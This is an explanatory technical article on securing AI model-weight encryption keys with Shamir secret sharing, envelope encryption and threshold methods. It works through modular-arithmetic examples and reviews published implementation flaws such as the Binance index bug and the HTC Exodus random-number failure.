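# Shamir secret sharing, threshold decryption and distributed key generation for model-weight keys

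## How model weights are encrypted and who might hold the key

Secret sharing splits a secret, usually a cryptographic key, among several parties so that a set number of them can recover it together while any smaller group learns nothing. Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented it independently in 1979. Later cryptographers developed threshold decryption, in which the parties use their pieces to decrypt a message without putting the key back together, and distributed key generation, in which they create the key jointly so that no one ever knows the whole key.

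These methods matter for AI because the valuable part of a model is its weights, a file of numbers. If a developer stores that file encrypted, anyone who can use the decryption key can obtain the model.

### What a thief gets

A weight is a number, adjusted during training, that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines it in roughly the same way. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting weights from theft cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Reproducing such a model from scratch also requires the computing power, the training data and the algorithms.

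Someone who copies the file needs far less, just the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's usage limits and monitoring, because those are part of the service around the model. The loss is permanent, since the developer can't recall a copied file and training a new model leaves the old one in circulation. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, it requires large frontier developers to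 publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders.

RAND's benchmarks cover five security levels. At the second level, stored weights are encrypted with at least 256-bit strength, and every key is kept in a key management system, a service that protects keys and performs operations with them on request. At the third, the machines that hold keys are not used for less sensitive work, and making a full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

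Software enforces that approval rule, and whoever administers the software can override its permission settings. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and the study's list of attacks includes bribery and extortion. Dividing the key into shares enforces the rule mathematically, because an administrator who overrides a permission setting still doesn't have the shares held by others.

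### From the file to the wrapping key

Developers rarely encrypt a large file directly under the key they care most about. They use two layers of keys, an arrangement that goes by the name of envelope encryption. Both layers can use a symmetric cipher, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts; the usual choice is AES with a 256-bit key. For a weight file, the procedure in Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* comes to this:

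1. The machine that writes the weights generates a random key, the data key (DEK), and encrypts the file with it. Google Cloud recommends AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode, which also attaches a tag that exposes tampering or a wrong key at decryption.
2. The key management service encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a second key, the wrapping key (KEK). The wrapping key never leaves the service.
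3. The machine stores the wrapped data key next to the encrypted file and keeps no unencrypted copy of it.
4. When someone wants to run the model, another machine fetches the file and the wrapped data key, has the service unwrap the data key, and decrypts the weights.

(The abbreviation KEK stands for key-encryption key, which AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts*, from Amazon's cloud business, gives as another name for the wrapping key.)

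Google Cloud's key management service accepts at most 64 KiB per request. Sending a one-terabyte weight file through it would take about 15 million requests, while unwrapping a 32-byte data key takes one.

A designer who wants several parties to control the weights would do better to divide the wrapping key than the data key. Google Cloud advises generating a new data key every time the data is written, so dividing data keys would mean new shares for every saved version of the model. The wrapping key lasts longer, and a single one can protect many data keys. Each use of it takes in only 32 bytes and returns 32, so people or devices in different places can plausibly do the operation together. It is also easy to replace because, as AWS's *About data encryption* points out, the owner re-encrypts only the data keys and leaves the bulk data alone.

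Even after the keys are replaced, a thief who has the old encrypted file, the old wrapped data key and the old wrapping key can still decrypt that copy.

Using one wrapping key to protect many data keys concentrates risk in that key. RAND's catalogue of real attacks includes a comparable case, Storm-0558, in which intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook and got into the accounts of dozens of organisations. If the wrapping key is split into shares, a thief has to steal from several places instead of one, but enough colluding share holders can still unlock everything at once.

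Dividing the wrapping key among several parties also does not protect the machine that decrypts the weights. That machine ends up with the data key and the readable weights in its memory, however many parties helped unwrap the data key. If the parties answer every request automatically, an attacker who controls the machine can obtain the data key by requesting it.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The methods for splitting a key treat it as a number and do their arithmetic modulo a prime p, which means dividing the result of each step by p and keeping the remainder. With p = 97, 60 + 50 = 110 leaves 13, and 10 × 10 = 100 leaves 3.

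Division also works, as long as the divisor isn't zero. Dividing 3 by 5 means finding the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 5. That number is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. A prime modulus guarantees that exactly one such number exists. Modulo 96, by contrast, 1 can't be divided by 2, because every multiple of 2 leaves an even remainder. A set of numbers in which all four operations work this way is called a field, and the numbers 0 to 96 form a finite field because there are finitely many of them.

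Shares are computed modulo 97 because ordinary arithmetic can leak information about the secret. If someone adds a random whole number from 0 to 96 to a secret in ordinary arithmetic, a very large sum shows that the secret is large. Modulo 97, every result is equally likely, whatever the secret is.

A real system uses a prime of around 256 bits, and the rules stay the same.

### A group in which discrete logarithms are hard

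Public-key methods also need an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo. The successive powers of 16 modulo the prime 389 are 16, 256, 206, 184, 221, 35 and so on. The 97th power is 1, after which the sequence repeats. These 97 values form a group because multiplying any two of them gives another one of them, and each has an inverse in the set. The number 16 is the generator of the group, and 97 is its order.

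The cycle length is deliberately the same 97 as before. Since the powers of 16 repeat every 97 steps, their exponents add modulo 97. For instance, modulo 389, 16⁶⁰ is 180 and 16⁵⁰ is 325. Their product, 58,500, leaves a remainder of 150, which is 16¹³, and 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. So a key that parties have shared modulo 97 can serve as an exponent in this group, and sums of shares become products of powers, which threshold decryption with discrete-logarithm keys relies on.

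In this group, 16⁴² is 25, and repeated squaring computes it in a handful of multiplications. Finding the exponent 42 from 16 and 25 is the discrete logarithm problem. Anyone can solve it here by trying at most 97 exponents, but in a well-chosen group with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, the best published attacks for ordinary computers take around 2¹²⁸ steps. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets this strength, called "128 bits", as the minimum for designs submitted to the US standards institute NIST, and lists the elliptic curve P-256 as one group for that level.

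### Public-key encryption

Public-key encryption uses one key to encrypt and a different key to decrypt, so the owner can publish the encryption key and keep the decryption key secret. Using the numbers above, let the private key be 42, which makes the public key 16⁴² = 25. Suppose a sender wants to encrypt a data key, represented here by the value 35.

The sender picks a random exponent, say 5, and computes 16⁵ = 221 and 25⁵ = 169 modulo 389. The sender then multiplies the message, 35, by 169 to get 80 modulo 389, and sends the pair (221, 80). The owner of the private key raises 221 to the power 42 and also gets 169, because (16⁵)⁴² = (16⁴²)⁵. Dividing 80 by 169 modulo 389 returns 35. An eavesdropper sees 25, 221 and 80, but needs one of the two secret exponents, or another way to find 169, to recover the message.

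This is ElGamal encryption. In practice, the two sides usually skip the multiplication and hash the common value (169 here) into a fresh symmetric key, which wraps the data key. Public-key encryption used only to deliver a symmetric key is called a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM).

AWS mentions the same combination of symmetric encryption for the bulk data and public-key encryption for the data key. This works well with a wrapping key whose private half is split among several parties, because a training cluster needs only the public key to wrap the data key for each new version of the model. The parties who hold the shares need to act only when someone wants to load a version.

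### Who does what, and how many it takes

A holder is any party that keeps a share, whether a person with a smartcard, a server or an organisation. The dealer is the party that knows the whole secret when it is split and hands out the shares; distributed key generation needs no dealer. The combiner is the machine that collects shares, or the results that holders compute from their shares, and computes the final result. The loader is the machine that receives the data key and decrypts the weights for use. One machine can be both combiner and loader, but a designer should still treat the roles separately, because an intruder in a combiner may learn the wrapping key, while an intruder in a loader learns at least one data key and the model it protects.

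A k-of-n arrangement has n shares, any k of which can recover or use the secret. Here, k is always the number of shares needed, and t is the number of holders an attacker controls. Secrecy requires t to be at most k − 1.

Many research papers use t for the number of shares needed to recover the key, but many others use it for the largest number of corrupted holders the scheme tolerates, so that recovery takes t + 1 shares. "Threshold 2" can therefore mean that recovery takes two holders or three, and an engineer who guesses wrong may ship a system in which two colluding holders can recover the key when the policy required three. Brandão and Peralta use separate letters, k for participation and f for corruption, and require designers to say which threshold applies to which security property.

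Raising k, the number of shares needed to recover the key, gives more protection against theft but less against loss. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, a thief who takes two shares learns nothing about the key, and the owner can lose two and still recover it. In a 4-of-5 arrangement, a thief who takes three shares still learns nothing, but the owner can lose only one. With n shares in total, the number that can be stolen safely, k − 1, and the number that can be lost, n − k, always add up to n − 1.

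An attacker who controls t holders can also read their shares and refuse to hand them over. The key stays secret only if t ≤ k − 1, and it stays usable only if t ≤ n − k. Adding these conditions gives n ≥ 2t + 1, so honest holders must be in the majority.

A passive attacker reads everything that the corrupted holders hold and receive, but those holders still follow the protocol. An active attacker can also make them deviate from it by sending false values or not responding. A 3-of-5 key is safe against a passive attacker with two shares, but an active attacker with the same two shares can send the combiner a false one, so that it computes the wrong wrapping key. Brandão and Peralta ask for a proof of security against active attackers. They also distinguish attackers who choose which holders to corrupt while the protocol runs, and mobile attackers, who move to new holders between runs.

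### What to ask of each method

The methods for dividing a wrapping key differ mainly in their answers to five questions.

1. Is the key secret below k shares? Some methods give perfect secrecy, where k − 1 shares fit every possible key equally well and no amount of computing helps. Others are safe only while some problem, such as the discrete logarithm, stays hard.
2. Are false shares caught? With no extra checking, the first symptom may be a failed tag when the loader tries to decrypt the weights. The failure shows that something went wrong, but not which holder lied, or whether the stored file was at fault instead.
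3. Does anyone ever know the whole key? The dealer may know it at the start and the combiner at the end, and for that long a single machine is worth robbing again.
4. Does it survive lost holders? Once more than n − k shares are gone, so is the key. If every copy of the weights was under it, the developer has lost the model as well.
5. Does it survive a quantum computer? A large enough one would solve discrete logarithms quickly, and a thief can copy the encrypted file and the wrapped data key today and wait. The data key is not the weak point here, since the effort of breaking AES-256 defines the highest of NIST's five post-quantum strength categories. A wrapping key that relies on discrete logarithms is.

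## Deciding whether to share the weight file or only its key

Secret sharing works on data of any size, so a developer could split the weights directly, without a wrapping key. If any three of five holders should be able to restore a 2 TB checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), the developer could give each holder a perfect share of the file. It could instead encrypt the file and spread the ciphertext across the holders, along with shares of the key. Or it could keep the ciphertext in one piece and split only the key.

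### Perfect shares of the whole file

With perfect shares, each holder stores 2 TB and the five together store 10 TB. No scheme with perfect secrecy can use smaller shares. If a thief has two shares, perfect secrecy requires that every possible file still be consistent with them. A third share determines the file, so each possible file needs a different third share. There must then be at least as many possible shares as possible files, so a share can't be shorter than the file. In arithmetic modulo 97, for instance, a secret has 97 possible values, so with two shares fixed, the third must also have at least 97.

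*Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira, 2025) credits this bound to Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983). The bound applies to the secret after compression, so a developer can shrink the shares only as much as the weights can be compressed.

Sharing the weight file also slows loading, because the loader has to fetch three shares, 6 TB in all, to obtain 2 TB of weights. Over a 10-gigabit link, that takes 80 minutes instead of 27. Developers also load the same checkpoint many times. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in GPU memory, describes providers running long-lived checkpoints on rented processors in many data centres. If 100 machines each load the model once, perfect sharing moves 600 TB instead of 200 TB.

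### Dispersing the ciphertext

Information dispersal stores a file on several machines so that it survives the loss of some of them. Michael Rabin introduced it in 1989, in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance*. If any three pieces must suffice, each piece is a third as long as the file. Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993), outlines a simple version, which works like this modulo 97:

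1. The dealer cuts the file into groups of three numbers. Let one group be 12, 5 and 3.
2. The dealer treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, 12 + 5x + 3x².
3. Holder 1 gets the polynomial's value at x = 1, which is 20. Holders 2 to 5 get the values at 2 to 5, which are 34, 54, 80 and 15 (112 less 97).
4. To restore the group, any three holders pool their values and solve for the coefficients. With a, b and c for the unknown coefficients, holders 1, 2 and 3 know that a + b + c = 20, a + 2b + 4c = 34 and a + 3b + 9c = 54. Subtracting neighbouring equations gives b + 3c = 14 and b + 5c = 20, so c is 3, b is 5 and a is 12.

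Shamir shares also come from a polynomial, but only one coefficient carries the secret and the rest are random. Dispersal fills every coefficient with data, so the pieces are short but leak information about the file. A thief with two pieces can narrow each group from 912,673 possibilities to 97. Repetition in the file also produces repetition in the pieces, as Resch and Plank point out in *AONT-RS* (2011).

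To solve this, Krawczyk has the dealer encrypt the file under a fresh random key, disperse the ciphertext, split the key into perfect shares and send each holder one piece of ciphertext and one key share. For the 2 TB checkpoint, each holder stores about 0.67 TB plus 32 bytes, and the total is 3.33 TB. For his own example, which also has five servers and a threshold of three, Krawczyk puts the total at 66% above the size of the original data, compared with 400% above for ordinary secret sharing.

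Two holders' key shares reveal nothing about the key, and their pieces of ciphertext reveal no more than the whole ciphertext would. Krawczyk uses this to prove that the scheme is about as strong as the cipher. Anyone who could learn something from two holders' shares could also break the cipher, by dispersing a complete ciphertext, making up two random key shares and applying the same attack. This works because the random shares look exactly like real ones.

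Ramp schemes also shorten the shares without encryption, by letting shares reveal some information about the secret even when there are too few to reconstruct it. Krawczyk objects that a designer can measure how much information leaks but not how much the leak matters. For example, an attacker with a few shares may be able to rule out a particular secret.

Aureliano and colleagues shrink Krawczyk's shares further by using blocks of ciphertext in place of the random numbers that hide the key. They prove the result optimal under reasonable assumptions about the cipher. For a 1,024-bit secret shared 2-of-3 under a 256-bit key, each share takes 1,024 bits with perfect secret sharing, 768 with Krawczyk's scheme and 640 with theirs. But on the 2 TB checkpoint, their method saves each holder about 21 bytes.

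Krawczyk also sketched a version that withstands altered shares by attaching fingerprints to them. Bellare and Rogaway (2007) found in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals* that the secrecy property he required of the cipher wasn't enough to make this version secure, because an attacker must also be unable to recover the cipher's key from a ciphertext. Practical ciphers meet this requirement, so the flaw was mostly theoretical.

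### All-or-nothing transforms

An all-or-nothing transform scrambles a file so that nobody can read any of it without having all of it. Rivest proposed it in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* (1997) to slow down attackers who guess short keys, since they would have to decrypt an entire message to test each guess. His transform picks a random key and encrypts each block of the file with it. It then hashes every encrypted block, combines the hashes with the random key by exclusive-or (adding bits without carrying) and appends the result as a last block. Recovering the key requires every block, because all the hashes must be recomputed and removed from the last block.

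Resch and Plank combined a modified transform with a form of dispersal. The dealer cuts the scrambled file into the first k pieces and computes the others from them. The holders need no separate key shares. Because one bad block would garble the whole file, a known value at the end is used to expose damage. Resch and Plank describe a broadcasting museum that used 64 TB of disks to store 40 TB of data, with any 10 of 16 pieces enough to recover it. IBM Cloud Object Storage also uses the method, according to *Data protection by means of fragmentation in various different distributed storage systems* (2017).

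Aureliano and colleagues cite later work showing that the combination gives weaker secrecy guarantees than Krawczyk's scheme. A more practical drawback for model weights is that the key is part of the stored data, so the developer can't keep the file in ordinary storage and entrust the key to other people.

### Comparing the designs

The table applies the three designs to the 2 TB checkpoint, with any three of five holders able to restore it.

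| | Perfect shares of the file | Krawczyk's scheme | Shares of the key only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holder stores | 2 TB | 0.67 TB and 32 bytes | about 32 bytes |
| Total storage | 10 TB | 3.33 TB | 2 TB for one copy |
| Traffic for each load | 6 TB | 2 TB | 2 TB |
| Thief robs one site | learns nothing | can't read anything | can't read anything |
| Thief has the whole ciphertext but too few key shares | no ciphertext exists | can't read anything | can't read anything |
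| Thief robs one storage site and the cipher later fails | learns nothing | learns up to a third of the weights | gets the whole model |

In Krawczyk's scheme, each site stores a key share beside its piece of the encrypted file, so a thief who robs any three sites gets both the ciphertext and the key, and can recover the model. *Revisiting Shared Data Protection Against Key Exposure* (Kapusta, Memmi and Rambaud, 2019) raises this objection to both Krawczyk's scheme and all-or-nothing transforms. If the developer splits only the key, a thief who has copied the ciphertext must still rob three key holders, who can be people with smartcards instead of storage servers.

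A leaked key does more damage when the ciphertext is in one place, because the thief then needs access to only one storage site to read everything. Krawczyk's scheme splits the ciphertext among several sites, but a thief with the key and the data from one site can still read part of the file. Kapusta and colleagues designed a scheme to prevent this. It mixes each block of ciphertext with its neighbour and divides the random starting value of the encryption among all the sites, so a thief with the key and the data from all but one site learns nothing. However, the developer needs the data from every site to load the model, and if one site's data is lost, the file can't be recovered without a backup.

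Only perfect sharing of the weight file keeps the weights secret if someone later breaks the cipher or, in the key-only design, the method that wraps the data key. This advantage is probably small, since AES-256 is unlikely to fail and a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

The perfect secrecy of Shamir sharing is also hard to preserve in practice. A 3-of-5 split uses two random numbers for every number in the file, or 4 TB of random data here. Secrecy then depends on a pseudorandom generator if the dealer expands a short random seed to that length, and on a cipher again if the dealer encrypts the shares to send them to the holders. Krawczyk made both points in 1993.

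Splitting the key doesn't protect the ciphertext from loss. Three full copies of a 2 TB ciphertext would survive the loss of any two and take 6 TB, while dispersing it so that any three of five pieces can rebuild it gives the same protection for 3.33 TB. Neither method weakens secrecy, because the ciphertext is unreadable without the key. For a large checkpoint that many machines load, it is therefore usually better to split only the key and store the ciphertext redundantly somewhere else.

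Krawczyk argued against sharing only a key because once the holders reconstruct it, everything encrypted under it is exposed, past and future. He preferred to share each message separately. Envelope encryption reduces this risk by giving each checkpoint its own data key. Threshold decryption reduces it further, because the holders can unwrap one data key without exposing the wrapping key. If they reassemble the wrapping key instead, they expose every data key encrypted under it, past and future.

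### A working file format with wrapped keys

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an encrypted version of Safetensors, a popular file format for model weights. It has the same layout as the key-only design, except that a single key service replaces the holders. A weight file consists of tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a weight matrix. The library encrypts each tensor with AES-256 under its own data key and wraps all the data keys under one master key. It stores the wrapped keys in the file's header, which is digitally signed and stays readable, so software can still find and load one tensor without decrypting the others.

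Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 707 tensors. Encrypting all of them added about 178 KB to a file of roughly 65 GB. Zhu and colleagues also timed the model in Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models:

| Qwen3-32B | Safetensors | CryptoTensors, encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to disk from PyTorch | 77 s | 150 s |
| Loading into Transformers | 21 s | 108 s |
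| Loading into vLLM | 8 s | 112 s |
| Speed in vLLM once loaded | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

The cipher causes little of the delay. When Zhu and colleagues loaded one 300 MiB tensor, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds. Copying the encrypted data took 0.185 seconds, and turning the result into a Python object took 0.168. When they saved a tensor of that size, an extra memory copy caused 78% of the added time and encryption caused 22%. At the measured loading rate, one machine would need about 43 minutes to load a 2 TB checkpoint, including about six minutes for decryption. A library that avoided the copies could be much faster.

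Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is trustworthy and leave its protection out of scope. Dividing the master key among several holders would address this gap, but the format would have to change first. When the service approves a request, it sends the master key to the loader, so an intruder there can unwrap the data keys of every file under that master key. If the holders never released the master key, they would have to unwrap 707 data keys for each full load of Qwen3-32B. It would be simpler to give each file its own master key and have the holders unwrap only that key.

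### The claim that sharing makes theft impossible

In *Xguard*, a white paper for a product that splits weight files into shares, PRIVATE.ME says it is "mathematically impossible" to learn anything about the weights from a single storage site. Perfect secret sharing does guarantee this for anyone with fewer shares than the threshold, but it requires each share to be as large as the original file. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, a 7 GB model therefore takes up 21 GB of storage, and each reconstruction requires 14 GB of downloads. At the speed the company reports for a 3-of-5 split, about 156 MB per second, reconstructing a 2 TB checkpoint would take about three and a half hours.

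The product may not provide even that guarantee. To detect tampering, it computes a keyed hash of each 4 MB chunk of weights and includes the hash and its key with each share. If every site receives both in full, someone at one site can guess a chunk's contents, hash the guess and compare the results. This could confirm which chunks of a customized model are identical to those of a public one, but it wouldn't reveal an unknown model.

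A thief can also attack the loader instead of the storage sites. The weights are reassembled there and, as PRIVATE.ME concedes, unencrypted. The company suggests keeping shares from k sites on the servers that run the model to speed up loading. A thief who breaks into one of those servers can rebuild the weights without breaking into any other site, even when the model isn't running.

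## Splitting a key with additive and Shamir shares

The simplest way to split a wrapping key is to give each holder a random number and make the numbers add up to the key. Let the key be 42, as in the ElGamal example, and work modulo 97. For five holders, the dealer picks four numbers at random, say 11, 80, 29 and 63, which add up to 183, or 86 modulo 97. The fifth share must then be 53, because 86 + 53 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. To recover the key, the combiner adds all five shares modulo 97.

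This is additive sharing, an n-of-n scheme. A thief with any four shares learns nothing about the key, because each possible key fits exactly one value of the missing share, and all 97 values are equally likely. For a key made of bits, the dealer can use exclusive-or instead of addition.

When every share is needed, losing any one of them loses the key. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an online election because one of its three trustees, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had lost his share of the decryption key and the voting system needed all three shares. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the association chose a 2-of-3 arrangement for the rerun.

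A dealer can build a 3-of-5 scheme from additive shares by splitting the key into ten pieces, one for each pair of holders, and giving each piece to the three holders outside that pair. Any two holders then lack one piece, while any three have them all. But each holder must store six pieces, and the number grows quickly. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with the same problem using padlocks. If any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, it needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. In Shamir's scheme, each holder stores a single share no longer than the secret.

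### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, k points with different x values determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less, and this is as true modulo a prime as it is on graph paper. Shamir's dealer makes the secret the polynomial's value at x = 0 and hands out its values at other points. A 3-of-5 split of the key 42 goes like this:

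1. The dealer picks a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders, here 97.
2. The dealer draws k − 1 random coefficients, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96. Let them be 15 and 7, so that the polynomial is f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x².
3. Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2) and so on, all modulo 97. Each share consists of this value and the holder's number, called the index.
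4. The dealer deletes the secret, the coefficients and the copies of the shares.

| Holder | f(x) in ordinary arithmetic | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 53 |
| 4 | 214 | 20 |
| 5 | 292 | 1 |

The deletion in step 4 matters because anyone who finds the coefficients can recover the key from a single share, since 64 − 15 − 7 = 42. In *Mind the Gap*, a study of how people use secret sharing in practice, Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues (2020) warn that a thief who finds leftover copies on the dealer's machine can skip collecting shares.

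Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 want to recover the key. The combiner multiplies each share by a number called a Lagrange weight (no relation to a model's weights) and adds up the results. Holder 1's weight comes from the polynomial (x − 3)(x − 5) / ((1 − 3)(1 − 5)), which equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 3 and x = 5. At x = 0 it equals 15/8, which is 14 modulo 97, because 8 × 14 = 112 leaves 15. In the same way, holder 3's weight is −5/4, or 23, and holder 5's is 3/8, or 61. If the combiner multiplies each of these polynomials by the matching share and adds them, the sum agrees with f at three points, so it must be f. At x = 0 this gives

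14 × 64 + 23 × 53 + 61 × 1 = 2,176, which leaves 42.

The weight of holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other participants j, so the weights depend on who takes part but not on the shares. Holders 1, 2 and 3 have weights 3, −3 and 1. The weighted sum of their shares is 192 − 9 + 53 = 236, which also leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

A sixth holder can be added by issuing f(6), which is 93, and the others keep their existing shares. The dealer can also replace all the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new polynomial whose constant term is still 42. Shamir recommended doing this often, because a thief can't combine shares from different polynomials.

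In Blakley's scheme of the same year, the shares are planes and the secret is a coordinate of the point where they meet. Shamir described it as somewhat less efficient than his own, and nearly all later work uses polynomials.

### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose a thief steals the shares of holders 1 and 3, which are 64 and 53. The thief knows that the polynomial has the form s + ax + bx² but doesn't know s, a or b. The shares give two equations, s + a + b = 64 and s + 3a + 9b = 53. Subtracting three times the first from the second leaves 6b = 2s − 139. For every possible key s, this gives exactly one b, and the first equation then gives exactly one a:

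| Possible key s | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 90 |
| 21 | 43 | 0 |
| 42 | 15 | 7 |
| 43 | 46 | 72 |

The full table has 97 rows. The dealer was equally likely to draw each of the 9,409 pairs of coefficients, so the shares don't make any row more likely than another. The same argument works for any threshold k, because k − 1 shares and a guess at the secret give k points, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most k − 1 passes through them.

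Shamir's proof treats the key as random. Tompa and Woll (1988), in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters*, drop this assumption and show that for any fixed key, the two stolen shares are equally likely to be any of the 9,409 pairs of numbers. So a thief who had narrowed the key to ten candidates still has ten after seeing two shares.

### Sharing a 256-bit key byte by byte

A dealer could share a 256-bit key using arithmetic modulo a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶. Many tools instead split the key into 32 bytes and share each byte with its own polynomial. They can do this in GF(2⁸), a field whose elements are the 256 possible bytes. Ordinary arithmetic modulo 256 wouldn't work, because 256 isn't prime and the integers modulo 256 therefore don't form a field.

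In this field, addition is exclusive-or. To multiply two bytes, a program treats their bits as the coefficients of two polynomials, multiplies the polynomials and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed polynomial, often x⁸ + x⁴ + x³ + x + 1. For example, the byte 2 stands for x and the byte 128 for x⁷. Their product is x⁸, which leaves the remainder x⁴ + x³ + x + 1, or 27. Every byte except 0 has an inverse, so the Lagrange weights exist and the same secrecy proof applies.

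HTC's Exodus 1, a smartphone with a cryptocurrency wallet, split a 256-bit key 3-of-5 in this way. According to *HTC EXODUS 1. Funds are SSSafu* (Bédrune, 2019), it used 32 polynomials of degree two, which takes 64 random bytes. Each share is 32 bytes plus a one-byte index. Since the index can't be 0, a byte-wise split can have at most 255 holders.

In *Audit-Report Privy.io Shamir Secret Sharing 02.2023*, Heiderich and Conde (2023) checked a widely available library for the security firm Cure53. They required, among other things, that the program draw each byte's polynomial independently. If two bytes of the key had the same random coefficients, a single holder could take the exclusive-or of the corresponding two bytes of their own share, which would cancel the random parts and leave the exclusive-or of the two key bytes.

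Byte-wise shares work for a symmetric wrapping key that the combiner will reassemble. An ElGamal private key that the holders will use without reassembling it needs shares that are numbers modulo the order of the group instead, because the shares serve as exponents.

### A false share changes the key

Suppose holder 3 sends the combiner 54 instead of 53. Holder 3's Lagrange weight is 23, so the combiner's result rises by 23 to 65. The combiner can't detect the error, because any three numbers from 0 to 96 lie on some parabola.

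If holder i adds d to their share, the recovered secret changes by d times their Lagrange weight. To change it by a chosen amount c, the holder adds c divided by the weight. Dividing by 23 modulo 97 is the same as multiplying by 38, so holder 3 can lower the recovered secret by 1, to 41, by subtracting 38 from their share and sending 15. Holder 3 has to know who else is taking part but doesn't need to know the key or anyone else's share. With byte-wise shares, a holder can flip chosen bits of the recovered key.

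Tompa and Woll used a shift of −1, which turns a valid secret into another valid secret unless the original was 0. This defeats the obvious defence of making only a few of the possible results valid secrets, in the hope that a false share will produce an invalid one. If the holders pool their shares openly, the cheater, holder 3, knows that the real key is 65 − 23 = 42, while the others believe it is 65.

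Their remedy is to use random indices instead of 1 to n and have each holder keep their index private. Cheaters then can't work out the Lagrange weights and don't know where an honest holder's point lies. This works even against cheaters who know the secret, but it makes the shares longer. By their formula, the prime must be about 322 bits long to keep two cheaters' chance of passing off a wrong 256-bit key below 1 in 2⁶⁴, and each share contains two numbers of that size.

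No scheme with perfect secrecy can reduce the chance to zero, since for any honest share and any wrong key there must be some set of false shares that fits both. Detection also comes too late to stop the cheaters from learning the secret. To make this unlikely, Tompa and Woll suggest hiding the real secret at a random place in a sequence of dummies, which the holders recover one at a time until they reach it. In a sequence of 100, cheaters have about a 1% chance of picking the right moment to cheat.

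With ordinary Shamir shares, a failed tag usually exposes a false share, but only at unwrapping. If the combiner wraps a new data key under the wrong key, 65, nothing fails at the time, and the holders discover months later that the correct key, 42, doesn't open it. Heiderich and Conde warned that Privy's library can return a wrong secret without any error, and suggested storing a hash of the secret to compare with the result. Storing a hash is safe for a random 256-bit key, but not for a short password that an attacker could guess. The hash also doesn't reveal who cheated, which takes verifiable secret sharing or extra shares.

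### Mistakes in the choice of indices

No holder may have index 0, because f(0) is the secret. In arithmetic modulo 97, an index of 97 is also 0, so f(97) is 42. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) describes a bug of this kind in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's library for threshold signatures, which let several parties sign with a shared key. The library let users choose their own index and rejected 0 but not multiples of the prime, so a malicious user could enter the prime itself and receive other users' secrets.

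When this happens, the leaked secret looks like any other share, and recovery still works. Trail of Bits, a security firm, listed six affected code bases, including most of the active copies of Binance's library. Five had fixes by December 20, 2021, although Binance and one other needed a second patch to correct a problem with the first.

The same libraries failed to check for two indices that are equal modulo the prime, such as 3 and 100. Computing the Lagrange weights then requires dividing by 100 − 3 = 97, which is 0 modulo 97, and this crashed the vulnerable programs. Even without the crash, the two holders would have the same share, so a group of three that included both would have only two distinct points and couldn't recover the key.

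Numbering the holders from 1 to n avoids both problems as long as n is smaller than the field's size. In the byte field, a program that stores the index in one byte would store holder 256's index as 0.

### Mistakes in the choice of coefficients

On HTC's phone, the random number function copied its output from the start of a 128-byte pool and never changed the pool between calls. The phone called this function once to create the key and again to draw the coefficients, so some coefficients repeated the key. A comparable mistake modulo 97 would be to use 42 + 15x + 42x². That polynomial has two unknown numbers instead of three, so two shares are enough to find them. Bédrune's attack on the phone used two shares and took about 0.2 seconds.

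After a firmware update in February 2019, the phone no longer filled the pool with random data at all, so the key had a fixed value. Each of the owner's five trusted contacts had received a share and an encrypted copy of the wallet's seed, the number from which the wallet derives all its other keys. Any one of them could now decrypt the seed and take the money. HTC fixed the problems by the end of March. With either bug, three contacts could still restore the wallet as intended, so testing recovery wouldn't have exposed it.

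If the dealer forgets to reduce the shares modulo a prime, the holders get the middle column of the table of shares: 64, 100, 150, 214 and 292. A thief with the first and third shares can calculate that the key is 21 + 3b, where b is the coefficient of x². Because b is a whole number and neither coefficient is negative, the key must be one of 11 values, from 21 to 51 in steps of three. The mistake is easy to spot because the shares get larger as the index rises and can be longer than the secret.

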